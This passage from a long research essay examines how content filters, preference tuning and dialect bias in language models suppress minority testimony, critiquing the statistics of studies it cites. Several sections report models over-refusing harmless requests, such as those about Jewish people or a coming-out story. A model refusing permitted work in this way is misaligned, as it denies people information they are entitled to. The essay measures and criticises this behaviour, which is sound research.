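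These retention rates are less informative than they look. The team picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so text that both had flagged, which is probably the worst, is underrepresented. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both usually answered "keep", they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reached, was therefore only (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46. Their reasons could also conflict. They wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because it made sex workers visible, but to remove similar advertisements because those treated sex workers as commodities. Such an advertisement is also weak evidence of what sex workers themselves have to say.

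A more basic problem is that the flag rates can mislead, because according to the paper they are percentages of the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Suppose a word list flags 30 in every thousand sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags another 10 per thousand about the first group and another 30 about the second. The word list then accounts for 75% of the first group's flagged sentences (30 of 40) and 50% of the second's (30 of 60), although it treated the groups identically. The published figures also don't quite fit the paper's description. If every sentence triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates must add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so it is unclear what the percentages are percentages of. They are certainly not shares of all mentions on the web, because the same Shutterstock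 list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions in the 2025 benchmark.

The Central American result is the least reliable. A list of sexual words is unlikely to match 99.3% of ordinary sentences about Guatemala or Panama, so the matches more likely came from a few sites with near-identical sexual advertisements. The paper doesn't report how many sentences or documents it had for each region, and it calculates the margins of error as if every sentence were independent. The usual correction divides the number of sentences by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sentences per document and ρ is how similar the filter results are within a document, from 0 to 1. If 500 sentences came from five pages of 100 near-identical sentences each (*m* = 100, ρ = 1), they would count as five independent sentences.

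The guardrails were also used outside their usual setting, because Stranisci and colleagues submitted isolated web sentences as if a user had typed them. Inan and colleagues (2023) note in *Llama Guard* that guarding a model's conversations differs from moderating what people write, both in the length and style of the text and in the range of harms. Among sentences that no filter had caught, Llama Guard's most frequent flags were for intellectual property and privacy, which seems odd for text already on the public web.

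The best-supported finding is the direction of the guardrails' gaps for transgender people and women, because it is the same in all three separately developed models. The cause is unclear, but all three tend to flag the same sentences as the Shutterstock list, so they may be flagging sexual content, and the web may contain more sexual text about women and transgender people than about men.

### Changing only the group

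An experiment can separate a model's reaction to a group from its reaction to the surrounding text by changing only the group's name. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. For each template, they took a model's error (1 or 0) on one group and subtracted its average error on the other six. The group's excess error is the mean of these differences over all templates.

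Before Wang and Song controlled for wording, one of the four language models they tested appeared to over-flag harmless sentences about Black people, at 10.4% against 3.6% or less for other groups. With identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for their own use, which the test suite contains for only some groups. This makes it more plausible that part of the gap in Stranisci and colleagues' audit also comes from what the sentences contain. It isn't conclusive, because Wang and Song tested different models, all from Chinese companies, on artificial sentences.

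The gap that remained after the control was in missed hate speech. Two models overlooked hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but labelled the version about trans people hate speech. This is compatible with the finding that guardrails flag mentions of women more often, because a system can block a harmless sentence that contains a sexual word and still let through contempt expressed in clean language.

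Reclaimed slurs matter for testimony because members of a group use them in their own writing. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Llama Guard 3 and seven other models on 300 social media posts, each judged by at least five members of the community concerned. No model reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Models can also flag harmless text that contains no slurs. *Safety-Flag* (2026) includes a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing, which two of the three models shown flagged.

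### Quality filters and dialect

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters on text from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web pages. They compared 235,490 documents labelled African American Language with an equal number labelled White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average, which makes those documents more likely to be removed. The labels came from the same doubtful classifier used in the C4 audit. The African American Language documents were also about a third shorter, so length may explain some of the difference.

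Their second experiment avoids the labelling problem by using texts of known origin. Most of the filters scored transcripts of African American speakers' conversations higher than hip-hop lyrics and tweets. But few such transcripts are online, and the researchers suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's share of a corpus more than filtering does. Still, the most strictly filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu, had the smallest share. The classifier found African American Language in 0.0009% of its documents, compared with 0.18% of those in RedPajama-v2.

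*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, also points to quality filters. A model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, but toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is a correlation across terms, and rare slang may simply be hard to predict. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to first-person testimony by running filters on website owners' descriptions of themselves. Removal rates varied with the topic and the part of the world the owner came from.

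In the 2025 benchmark, whether women or men were removed at higher rates depended on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of people with Wikidata entries in samples of Common Crawl and applied seven filters. The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. The Shutterstock list, for instance, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The two quality filters removed far more mentions overall, and removed men at higher rates than women. The stricter one, modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended, cut 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

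In the benchmark's samples, women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Calculated from the published rates, their share would be 21.2% after the Shutterstock list and 24.7% after the stricter quality filter. A developer who checked only the word list would conclude that filtering reduces women's visibility, although the quality filter makes a far larger cut and raises their share. The benchmark counts mentions of well-known women, not women's testimony, and cannot show whether pages written by women fared better.

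The quality filters did little to remove abuse. The stricter one kept 69.3% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences. This matters because some developers rely on a quality filter alone. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, says the model's developers ran no toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu because the educational classifier had already been so selective. An educational classifier may well remove more abuse than the filters in the benchmark, but that needs testing.

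Image filters also remove both too much and too little. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited a standard method that keeps an image only if a model finds that it matches its caption. The method excluded material about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries at higher rates, but left sexually explicit images in the data.

### Refusals that depend on the group in the request

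A chatbot can also treat groups unequally by refusing requests about them. Refusing a hateful request protects the group it targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for degrading texts and filled each with 41 groups. The three models they tested, from the GPT-4o generation, refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Americans, Canadians, the French or Taoists. GPT-4o's differences by gender were not statistically significant. The less protected groups could face more machine-written slander, but the models did not leave out anything members of these groups had said.

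Refusing a harmless request about a group withholds information. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful prompts. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud of their Jewish heritage, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

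Al Hasan and Biswas also checked whether some groups' refusal rates were high because the benchmark has more toxic prompts about them. They recalculated each rate as if every group had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts. This changed Llama 3 8B's rates by 1.16 percentage points at most. However, the harmless prompts about Jewish people are still worded differently from those about other groups, and only a test like Wang and Song's would rule out wording as the reason for the different refusal rates.

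Refusals can also vary with the identity a researcher assigns the model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), some models never refused a harmless task when playing a Black person, while others refused 40% of the time. The Llama models also refused 41.5% of the time when playing a White person, so high refusal rates did not affect only minority personas. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a questionnaire about abortion stigma in the role of 627 people. The model refused for 75.0% of people whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of White people. The "Other" group must have been small, since the model refused for at most 64 people in any run. Even so, a researcher who used these simulated answers in place of a survey would lose most of that group's responses.

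### What filters are for, and what developers could publish

Unfiltered text also harms the groups that filters over-flag. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering. If pornographic sites supply many of the sentences about transgender women, a model learns about these women from pornography as well as from their own accounts. Keeping every mention of a group can therefore leave its members with less influence on the model's answers.

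In the study by Deas and colleagues, readers judged 28.9% of the African American Language left in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both proportions were higher without the word list, so it did remove some unsuitable text. The readers barely agreed with one another on these two questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. They agreed much more about authorship, and thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Some of these texts were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

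A good filter would distinguish a speaker from someone imitating them, and a pornographer from the woman he writes about. Better accuracy seems possible. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B did each less than 1% of the time. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human moderators flagged 2.4% of random posts, Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6%, and several other models flagged more than 20%.

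Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish, with every filter list, how often it flags text that mentions different groups. Outsiders can rarely find this out. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent developers release neither their filtering code nor its results. Google's report on its Gemma models describes filtering in a couple of general sentences. The C4 audit was possible because an unfiltered version of the corpus existed for comparison. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects before using it.

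A single flag rate per group would not be enough, because the rates above depend so much on the choice of base. Developers would also need to report how many documents and websites each rate is calculated from, what happens when only the group's name changes, and how members of the group judge a sample of the deletions. Equal rates would be the wrong target, since a developer could reach them by deleting more harmless text about men.

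Publishing the rates would expose a problem but not solve it. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not close. Chance and Chang found that explaining reclaimed slurs in the instructions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

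## How preference tuning merges judgments and narrows answers

An account that gets past the filters can still drop out of a chatbot's answers if raters prefer answers without it. Preference tuning combines many people's choices into a single score, and training on that score can make the chatbot give one kind of answer almost every time, even if only a modest majority preferred it.

### From paired answers to a tuned model

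Preference tuning starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training on sample conversations. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers then use raters' choices between paired answers to build a reward model, which assigns each answer a number, *r*. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

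P(rater picks A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The chances depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding the same number to both doesn't change them. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that best predict the raters' choices.

The developers then tune the chatbot to produce high-reward answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate for text like the text that raters saw. A number called β sets its size, and the best trade-off has a simple form:

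tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(*r*/β)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all answers makes the probabilities add up to 1.) Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It is designed to produce the same tuned model, so the arithmetic is the same.

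Suppose a town's tap water is orange only in one small neighbourhood. One answer about the town's water gives just the utility's test results, while another also includes what the neighbourhood's residents report. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Tuning then multiplies the original odds in favour of the first answer by (7/3)^(1/β). If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the results are as follows.

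| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of outputs that include the residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 30 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 0.02% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, even a 55% preference for an answer would lead the model to give it 88% of the time.

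These figures describe the mathematical optimum for a choice between two answers. A real chatbot has countless possible answers, training usually stops short of the optimum, and the reward model scores answers to most prompts by extrapolating from similar prompts. The formula therefore shows the direction of the effect and roughly how large it could be, but it cannot predict how often a particular chatbot will mention the residents.

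There are good reasons to want some concentration. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not repeat it in half its answers. For example, even if half of all raters thought that boiling water removes lead, a chatbot should not tell half its users so. Slocum and colleagues add that raters make mistakes. In a widely used data set from Anthropic, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to chance. Giving extra weight to the majority cancels such errors, but it also discounts the judgments of residents of one neighbourhood, who have different water, as if they were errors too.

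### Different raters, one score

A 70% majority can come about in several ways. Out of 100 raters, 70 may firmly prefer the first answer and 30 the second. All 100 may lean the same way, each picking the first answer seven times in ten. Or 40 may prefer the first answer while the other 60 see no difference, so that half of them pick it by chance. The reward gap is 0.85 in every case. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting disagreement from passing inconsistency, or either of these from raters who would have said "neither".

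*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, a reward model learns to rank answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by its average share of the vote against every other candidate. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model flexible enough to fit anything. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, treats the result as established.

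Preference tuning can overrule a majority, although people often describe it as majority rule. It works like a Borda count, which scores each answer by its average share of votes against the others. Suppose answer A gives only the test results, B gives the results and the residents' reports, and C gives only the reports. If 55% of raters rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, then A gets 55% against each of the others, for an average of 55%. B gets 45% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 72.5%. C averages 22.5%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A.

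In this example the rule helps the residents, but only when C is among the answers. Without C, raters compare only A and B, and A wins. The developer who decides which answers to show raters, or who lets the original model generate them, therefore influences the outcome without changing anybody's opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a Borda count also gives raters a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 55% pretended to rank B last, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win.

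The count also leaves out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Suppose that 80% of students lose one point of benefit from reading an irrelevant paragraph about the grants, and 20% gain ten points from learning about them. Including the paragraph adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student on average, but four in five students prefer the answer without it.

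More raters would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit the tuned model delivers. Weighting people by how strongly they feel could let a small group with extreme demands dominate.

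### What forced choices and majority labels discard

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a paired choice records neither the rater's reasons nor the strength of her preference, and it doesn't let her separate what she likes from what she thinks would be good for the public. Paired choices also often leave out indifference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Among pairs of models that users rated almost equally, half had ties in at least 21.1% of comparisons. Dropping these ties makes the winner's lead look larger than it was.

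In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and regions to judge answers to 107 prompts about matters on which Malaysians might reasonably differ. Three people judged three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by at least two raters, so a method that keeps only one answer would discard another that most raters accepted. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and formed a federation with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963, so both dates have a claim to be right.

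The 79% is weaker evidence of shared local viewpoints than it appears. Raters accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each rating had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The paper also reports that answer position A won 57 prompts, against 36 for B and 14 for C, although B received slightly more approvals in total. Random ratings would produce much the same pattern if ties went to the earlier letter. The study does establish that these raters found most answers acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of local viewpoints. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A real one would give near-equal answers near-equal rewards, and the runner-up would disappear only later, because of a low β.

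Majority labels have a similar effect on the classifiers that developers use as filters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Labellers who disagreed had usually highlighted many of the same words as their reason, so the disagreement seems to come from different standards for what counts as hateful or offensive more than from carelessness.

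A standard classifier trained on the majority label was right about 80% of the time on undisputed posts and 58% on disputed ones. Training it on how labellers split, such as two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive, made no significant difference. A version that modelled 106 labellers separately scored 54.5% on disputed posts, though it was less confident in its mistakes. It then averaged the 106 predictions, which reintroduced much of the merging it was meant to avoid. Scoring against one correct label is also an odd test for such a model, since reproducing a minority's view counts as an error. The experiment used small text classifiers, and Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesise that the findings extend to reward models.

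Some of the ratings that merging discards never reflected an opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, then answered differently months later. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from two data sets, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Consistency is an imperfect test, because two raters can both pass it while answering different questions, if one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "comforting". And if people who work in a second language look less consistent, removing inconsistent raters could exclude them as a group.

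The choice of raters also matters. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, observes that companies train on the choices of a few thousand people and then serve billions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a finding that tuned models moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-off and educated people and away from those of older and religious people. A more representative panel would change which answers win, but tuning would still apply the same formula to the panel's minority.

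### How much narrower the answers are

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of chatbots with the web. They prompted 27 systems on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to historical figures in 12 countries, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

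The researchers scored diversity with a measure that ecologists use for species. If *p* is the share of all claims that fall into a given group, the score is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), summed over the groups. Ten equally common groups score 10. If one group contains 91% of the claims and nine others contain 1% each, the score is about 1.6.

The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse system. The true gap is probably wider, since the sample of search results was less complete. Most systems scored much lower than GPT-5. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical system scores 940 when answering from memory, and giving it web pages to draw on adds about 656. Small models were more diverse than large ones, and newer versions were more diverse than older ones in every family except Alibaba's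 Qwen.

This comparison cannot show whether preference tuning caused the gap, because every system in it had already been through further training and there were no untuned versions for comparison. Search results also come from many authors, while each chatbot's two hundred answers come from a single model. A more diverse set of claims is not always better, since a false rumour raises the score as much as a witness's true report. The study's more specific finding about whose claims survive is that, for five of the eight countries tested, the models' English answers matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language, and no country showed the reverse.

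In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) also found that leading models keep giving a few standard answers to questions that have many valid ones.

The best evidence on what causes answers to narrow comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers used Olmo 3, a family of models with a copy released after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt from each copy, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

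The version meant for ordinary conversation lost 38% of the original model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, 23% in DPO and 5% in a final round of reinforcement learning, leaving 34%. A sister version trained to reason at length lost 62% in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% in DPO, by which point it had much less diversity left. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Preference tuning with DPO therefore accounts for about a third of the conversational model's loss, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers, accounts for more than half.

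The training data seem to matter as much as the method. The reasoning model was trained on the outputs of only two other models. The conversational model started from that narrowed model, but its sample answers came from a wider range of sources, and on a typical task it regained 40% of the variety the first had lost. The two versions also differ in other ways, and all the models are small and from one family, so the result is suggestive and may not hold for other models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports it with experiments in which fine-tuning made outputs more or less varied depending on the model and the data.

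In the Olmo study, the reasoning model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, compared with 62% on the average task. The tuned models' wording often became more varied even as the meaning converged. A user who asks the same question five times may therefore get five differently worded paragraphs with the same content, and has no reason to suspect that the untuned model would have given a wider range of answers.

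Part of the loss of variety was an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, they found that much of the variety lost on one programming test had been in mistakes. In creative writing, both tuned versions beat the original in over 97% of comparisons, although their stories resembled one another more. We can't tell from the diversity scores whether losing variety in residents' accounts of their tap water is more like losing errors or more like losing variety in stories.

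### Existing policies and new ones

A narrow range of answers can also lean in one direction. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour whatever is already in place, and ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the results. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

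The researchers built 24 scenarios from four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses. The chatbots advised going ahead with the existing plan about 70% of the time and with the new one about 34%. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on the chatbot. Most of the responses are repetitions with a different percentage, so the study is narrower than the number of responses makes it look. In separate tests of advice on recipes and home heating, the researchers saw no strong sign of the same bias.

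Since the paired prompts differ only in what is already in place, the framing must have caused the difference in the chatbots' answers. The design doesn't identify which stage of training made them respond to the framing. Raters may prefer cautious advice, the training text may contain more defences of existing policies than of hypothetical ones, or both. Some of this preference for existing policies may also be reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks and an existing policy has at least lasted so far. Human advisers have the same tendency, but PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports on an experiment in which language models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

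None of these prompts contained testimony from anyone affected. But people who complain about a policy usually want it changed, so advice that leans towards existing arrangements puts them at a disadvantage before anyone considers their evidence. When the Flint council voted in March 2015 to stop using the river, such advice would have leaned towards keeping it, although a year earlier it would have leaned towards staying with Detroit's water.

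### Better questions and gentler tuning

Some remedies change what developers ask raters. Asking raters the same question twice shows which of them hold lasting views, and a "no preference" button lets them record indifference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that paired choices cannot reveal hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. These methods all take more of the raters' time. Developers can also use ties they already have. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) explains that newer versions of DPO treat two equally good answers as a tie instead of forcing one to lose.

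Slocum and colleagues change the tuning formula. In the standard version, a single number, β, controls both how close the tuned model stays to the original and how sharply it favours the majority's choice. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses a second number, α, to control how sharply the model favours the majority. If the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers and 70% of judgments favour one, the tuned model gives that answer 70% of the time with α at 1 and about 84% of the time with α at 0.5. In tests on a small open model, the method added variety with less loss of quality than the usual method of making word choice more random. However, quality fell as α approached 1, and intermediate values gave the best results.

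Proportional output is also a strange goal for questions like the one about the town's water. By chance, seven users in ten would read only the test results, and three in ten would also learn about the orange water. Proportional output makes more sense for a model meant to simulate a survey.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. Developers can read a wide range as a sign that raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. The researchers tested the model on a mixture of two sets of ratings, one from raters told to reward helpfulness and the other from raters told to reward harmlessness. The answers' text could explain at least 0.77 of the variation in scores on either set alone but only 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without anyone pointing it out. *Variance-aware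 Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that comparisons alone do not determine both the average and the spread of scores, and adds coarse quality labels to solve this.

How a developer should use the spread depends on the subject. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its range, which cut how often the reward model preferred answers to malicious "jailbreak" prompts from 25% to 13%. That rule is sensible for dangerous requests, but for contested testimony it would penalise any answer that some raters disliked and favour blander ones. For testimony, it is safer to use the spread to flag disagreements for a person to review.

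### Tuning for groups and individuals

Developers can also fit a separate reward model for each group of raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual approach, which groups raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fits one model per country. It discards pairs of answers on which local raters agree with a general-purpose reward model, so that training focuses on distinctive local preferences, and then gives less weight to divergent choices.

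Separate models keep a small group's choices from being outweighed by everyone else's, but each model has less data to learn from, and the groups have minorities of their own. In a 2024 survey that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% of young Malaysians favoured keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A single Malaysian reward model would merge the two sides' judgments, just as a global model merges those of different countries. Someone also has to decide which group's model answers a given user.

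If one chatbot must serve everyone, developers can tune it for the group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, maximises the average reward of whichever group has the lowest average. Suppose an answer that omits the residents scores 9 with a 70% majority and 2 with a 30% minority, while one that includes them scores 6 and 7. The method chooses the answer that includes the residents because its lowest group score is 6 rather than 2, even though its overall average is lower (6.3 against 6.9).

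However, comparisons do not show which group is worst off. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to all of a group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Adding 5 to the minority's scores above makes them 7 and 12. The worst case is now 7 for the answer that omits the residents and 6 for the one that includes them, so the method now favors omitting them, although nobody has changed their mind. Developers have to decide how to compare satisfaction across groups before the method can protect anyone. The method also gives a small group a great deal of influence, whether its members have relevant experience or are mistaken.

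Personalisation goes further and learns a reward for each user. Nobody can collect enough choices from one person to train a whole reward model, so methods such as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learn a few shared components and describe each person as a weighted mix of them. One component might reward detail and another caution. A handful of choices is enough to estimate a person's weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* then uses the personal models as potential jurors, so the problem of combining judgments returns later.

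Gârbacea argues that personalisation serves people with minority tastes better without serving the majority worse. This is convincing for tone, length and technical depth. Testimony is different, because people often need to hear accounts they would not have chosen. An official who finds residents' complaints tiresome would get fewer of them, and a resident who distrusts the utility might never see a valid test result. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of filter bubbles and manipulation and proposes personalising only within fixed safety limits. For questions of fact, those limits would have to include the relevant evidence, whatever the user prefers, or the chatbot will end up telling people what they want to hear. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the user has a stable preference to learn at all.

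### Answers that set out several views

The remaining option is to include the disagreement in the answer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* calls this Overton pluralism, where the model presents the range of reasonable responses to a question. Every user then sees the residents' reports and the test results together, and the developer doesn't need to know who the user is. The alternatives are steerable pluralism, where the model adopts a particular perspective on request, and distributional pluralism, where its answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

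Such answers work only if they keep the content of each view. A good answer would say that households in one neighbourhood have reported orange water since the supply changed, that the utility's samples met the standard, and that its sampling method could have missed lead. Someone must judge which views are reasonable and how much evidence supports each, which is partly a question of justice. Presenting a well-tested finding and a baseless rumour as equals would give the rumour a credibility excess.

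*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reported in June 2026 that developers had not yet applied pluralistic methods to widely available models. An instruction to present several views can also conflict with the rest of the tuning. If raters find the fuller answer long-winded and choose the shorter one 70% of the time, tuning at a β of 0.1 makes the model leave the residents out again.

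## How models weigh a speaker's report

When a resident tells a chatbot that her tap water has turned orange, the weight it gives her report can depend on who she seems to be. Spelling, grammar and accent give clues to a person's background, and sometimes the prompt states it. Many models rate people who write in a dialect as less educated or less articulate than people who say the same thing in the standard language. Some models also ignore a report completely when the prompt describes the speaker as a member of a particular group.

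### Dialect as a clue to the speaker

Sociolinguists study prejudice about speech by playing people recordings in different dialects and asking them to describe the speakers, a method called matched guise. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. Models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 linked the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality, as *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) recounts. But when the prompt mentioned race, the models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026). The contrast was sharpest in models tuned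 on human feedback, which suggests that tuning had reduced negative responses to the word "Black" without doing the same for the dialect.

Harvey and colleagues argue that the tweets in these pairs differ in more than dialect. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions, following instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. They were also told to keep swear words but cut many of them. In more than 10% of the pairs, the African American English tweet contains more swear words than the standard version, so a model that gives the tweet's author negative adjectives may be reacting to the swearing. This makes the size of the effect Hofmann found hard to know, but it doesn't overturn the finding.

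The texts in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) contain little swearing because they come from Wikipedia. The researchers paired 350 texts in seven dialects, from Low German to Bavarian, with standard German versions. They showed each pair to ten models as the work of Writer A and Writer B, and asked the models to divide ten adjectives between the two. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit a stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite, minus 1. A score of 0 means no pattern. If each writer gets five adjectives and four of each five fit, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

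GPT-5 Mini scored a perfect 1.0 for "uneducated", meaning it leaned the same way every time. The score doesn't measure how strongly it leaned, because the task forces a choice for every adjective. In a second task, the models recommended jobs, homes or workshops for the two writers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the decisions about education, such as which writer should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers, meaning it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time.

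To check whether the models were biased against irregular text in general, the researchers added random typos and stray words to standard German texts. For every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against dialect than against these altered texts. When large and small models from the same family differed significantly in their job, home and workshop decisions about the texts, the larger model was always more biased.

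Telling a model that someone writes in a dialect usually produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite for race. Bui and colleagues suspect that developers work on racism and sexism but overlook dialect. The models associate dialect with rural life, which has some basis because German dialects have more speakers outside the cities. They also judge dialect writers to be careless or uneducated, which matters more for testimony because people use both as reasons to doubt a report.

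### Comparing, completing and understanding

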